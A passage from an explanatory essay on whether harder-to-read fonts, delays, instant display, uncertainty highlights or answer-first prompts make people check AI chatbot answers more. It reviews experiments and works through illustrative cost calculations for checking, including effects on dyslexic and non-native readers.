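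Readers of the script font reported putting in more effort than readers of Comic Sans, but they understood no more. They may have spent the extra effort making out the letters. The loss of motivation could matter more outside the laboratory, where a chatbot user who loses patience can skim the answer or stop reading.

Hard-to-read text may also create false memories. Sanchez and Naylor (2018), in *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories*, asked 51 students to memorize lists of related words, such as "nurse", "sick" and "medicine". With a hard-to-read font, students recalled no more of the words correctly than with Arial, but they were about twice as likely to "remember" a related word that was not on the list, such as "doctor" (on an average of 1.69 of the six lists, compared with 0.84). The study is small, but it raises the possibility that people would misremember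 what a hard-to-read AI answer said.

Proofreading is closer to checking than any of these memory tasks. According to Cui and Liu, a study by Cushing and Bodner found that Sans Forgetica made people worse at spotting typing errors and no better at spotting wrong words or bad grammar. The font may have drawn attention to the shapes of the letters and away from the errors.

### Difficulty and the payoff of checking

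Harder text could make people doubt an answer and still not lead them to check it, because it may also make the check take longer. In the museum example, good writing lowered the believed chance of error, p, from 10% to 5%, and the user skipped the check. Suppose harder text brings p back to 10%. If the check still takes 1.5 minutes, the checking formula, V = p × d × L − C, gives 0.10 × 0.6 × 30 − 1.5 = +0.3 minutes, and the user looks up the opening hours. If the harder text also lengthens the check to 2.2 minutes, V falls to −0.4 minutes and the user still skips it. The check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.8 minutes, so the harder text must add less than 18 seconds.

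Making text harder to read raises C more for some checks than for others. People have to read an answer whether or not they check it, so that effort is not part of C. A difficult chatbot answer also doesn't make the museum's website harder to read. But someone comparing a long report with its sources has to keep returning to the report, so difficult text would add most to the checks that already take the most work.

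It could also lower d, the chance that a check finds an error, as the proofreading result suggests. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.5 in the museum example, V would be zero even with p at 10% and no extra cost.

Harder text would change few decisions. With p at 5% and a check that takes 1.5 minutes, checking is worthwhile if an error would lose the user more than 50 minutes. With harder text, p at 10% and a check that takes 2.2 minutes, the threshold is about 37 minutes. Harder text therefore adds a check only when an error would lose the user between 37 and 50 minutes. If the loss is smaller, the user skips the check either way, and if it is larger, the user would have checked anyway and now takes longer to do so. All users would also spend extra time reading every answer, including the 90% that are right.

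These numbers are only illustrative. No published experiment appears to have given people deliberately rough or hard-to-read AI answers and recorded whether they checked them. Researchers have more often changed how fast the output appears.

### Slower words

Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a dissertation at the University of Central Florida, tested how well people notice inconsistencies in AI-generated passages. One experiment presented the passages at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People noticed more of the inconsistencies at 100 words per minute than at 600, but they were also more inclined to report an inconsistency whether or not there was one. Their ability to tell faulty passages from sound ones did not improve.

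For example, a reader could go from catching 50% of faulty passages and wrongly flagging 16% of sound ones to catching 69% and wrongly flagging 31%, with no change in d′. If 10 passages in 100 were faulty, this reader would catch about two more errors and raise 13 or 14 more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off when errors are serious and a flag only leads to a quick check, but it is a bad one if the reader rejects whatever they flag.

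The result is also weak support for making output harder to process. Most people cannot comfortably read 600 words per minute, so the fastest text was probably the hardest to process, yet people flagged the least in it. Slow presentation may help because it gives people time to think.

People can also be suspicious of AI in general and still be misled by particular errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which an intervention reduced people's trust in AI as a source of information but not the influence of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning.

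### Delayed answers

A delay gives people time to think without making the text harder to read. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, tested delays with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. They became more selective about which advice to follow, which is better than becoming more suspicious of all of it.

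In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. People can do this with a visual task because they can form their own estimate by looking at the picture. Someone waiting for a chatbot to give a museum's opening hours can't work out the answer in the meantime.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to complete writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer. The delay made no significant difference to how often people sent new prompts or copied text. However, those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers slightly less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1 in both other groups).

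Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five said they used the time themselves, for example to reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed errors. But if a pause makes an answer seem better considered, it could lower p and so reduce checking.

A delay can also lower trust. Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* summarizes nine studies with 1,928 people, who consistently rated an algorithm's slow predictions as lower in quality than its fast ones. People seem to think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for extra effort. They may think differently about a chatbot writing a long piece of advice.

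### The same text shown gradually or all at once

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found that whether an answer appears gradually or almost at once can strongly affect how people judge it. They used votes from the French arena compar:IA. When someone repeated an earlier question, a random draw decided whether a model wrote a new answer, which appeared gradually, or the site saved money by showing a stored one, which appeared almost at once.

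People voted on 265 texts both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. People were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once. Part of this penalty may come from the contrast with the other answer, which was usually still appearing on the screen.

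A developer could therefore make people more critical of an answer by showing it all at once. But the text was just as accurate either way, so the added criticism doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong. The result also conflicts with the idea that a fast answer seems more fluent and so more reliable.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that longer waits improved an answer's chances of winning. However, longer waits made follow-up questions less likely. Visitors asked a second question in 22% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points. The study did not sort these questions by purpose, but some follow-up questions challenge an answer or ask for its source, so delays might discourage checking within the chat.

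### Highlighting doubtful passages

An alternative is to interrupt readers only where an error is likely. Suppose an AI report makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and d, L and C have the same values for each claim as in the museum example.

| Claims the user checks | Wrong claims among them | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, in hard-to-read text (2.2 minutes per check) | 10 | −40 minutes |
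| All 100, in ordinary text | 10 | +30 minutes |
| 20 highlighted at random | 2 | +6 minutes |
| 20 highlighted by a system that finds most errors | 8 | +114 minutes |

Accurate highlights save nearly four times as much as checking everything because they show the user where to look, while random highlights save very little. The value of interrupting the user with highlights therefore depends almost entirely on how well they predict errors.

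Existing highlights may not be accurate enough. The red highlights in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* raised agreement with the AI from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The highlights showed how low a probability the model assigned to each word. This can be misleading, because a word may get a low probability just because a synonym was also likely, and a false date may get a high one.

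*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, suggests another problem. Readers may assume that a system has checked whatever it did not highlight. This is most dangerous when a model repeats a false claim consistently, because tests for contradictions miss it. In the example above, the good system still misses two of the ten errors, and readers might examine those two less closely than if nothing were highlighted.

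The diagram of arguments in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had a more encouraging effect. People who saw it searched the web less overall, but they searched for 34% of the questions the AI had answered wrongly and only 16% of those it had answered correctly. People who saw only the text showed no significant difference between the two. The diagram may have helped people choose which answers to check by showing them the arguments against a claim, but their final answers were no more accurate.

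The amount of highlighting also matters. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which colored highlights for low confidence, omissions and disputed claims acted as "speed bumps" that encouraged critical reading. People kept skimming when there were too few highlights and found them a burden when there were too many. Experiments with an evidence display that was always correct suggest that people use accurate signals, so producing an accurate signal is probably harder than getting people to use it.

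### Asking people to answer first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some, such as explanations and confidence scores, help people understand how reliable the system is. Others get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a person's routine so that they think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that these can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making.

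Answering first takes effort, but a disagreement with the AI then suggests that something may be wrong. Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 66% of the questions, and the AI will be wrong on only 4.5% of those. They will disagree on the other 34%, and there the AI will be wrong 21% of the time. If checking is worthwhile above an 8.3% chance of error, as in the museum example, the person should check the disagreements and accept the rest.

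In the same example, a person who always kept their own answer when the AI disagreed would be wrong on 79% of those questions. This is underreliance, or rejecting good advice. The method also works less well when people and the AI make the same mistakes. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who first gives the incorrect answer "10 cents" and then sees the AI give it too may become more confident in it.

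People ask chatbots many questions that they couldn't first try to answer themselves. The teacher who reads that poetry boosts memory by 27% has no figure of their own to compare it with. Before reading the summary, they could still write down what kind of evidence would support such a number, but few people would do this for every question.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) says that cognitive forcing can add mental work and lead to underreliance, and argues against using one remedy for everyone. Its researchers recorded 77 people using a chatbot with planted misinformation for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and went through the material in more detail.

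A chatbot could use such signs to decide when to interrupt. It might ask a user who pastes a whole paragraph into a report whether they have opened the source. This would spare most users the extra work, but frequent copying can be harmless, for example when the user has already checked the text.

### User preferences and accessibility

People may avoid a tool that is deliberately harder to use. In the experiment by Tietz and colleagues, participants rated the same article 3.94 out of 6 for interest in Arial, but 3.15 in the script font. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use an AI system again. Students in a laboratory usually finish the text they are given, but chatbot users can switch to a competitor that is easier to read, even if it is no more accurate.

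Harder text would also burden some readers more than others. Dyslexia makes reading slow and effortful, so a font that mildly annoys one reader could stop another from finishing. People with limited English often depend on common words and simple sentences, and some use chatbots to get them. In the museum example, suppose that harder text raises p to 10% for everyone but adds 0.2 minutes to the check for one reader and a full minute for another. V, the net gain from checking, is then 0.1 minutes for the first reader and −0.7 for the second, so the reader who struggles more skips the check.

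Direct evidence on these groups is lacking. The closest research, cited by Geller and colleagues, found that strong spellers gained more from Sans Forgetica than weak spellers, and that people with less working memory benefited less from hard-to-read text. Many of the experiments also left out the people most likely to have trouble. Tietz and colleagues included only native German speakers, and the largest experiment by Geller and colleagues accepted only monolingual English speakers with normal or corrected vision.

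Highlighting and questions leave the text readable, but they need careful design too. Some color-blind readers may not notice red highlights, and screen readers, which read text aloud for blind users, may not announce them. Both groups could read or hear a written label such as "no source found", and they would also know what to check.
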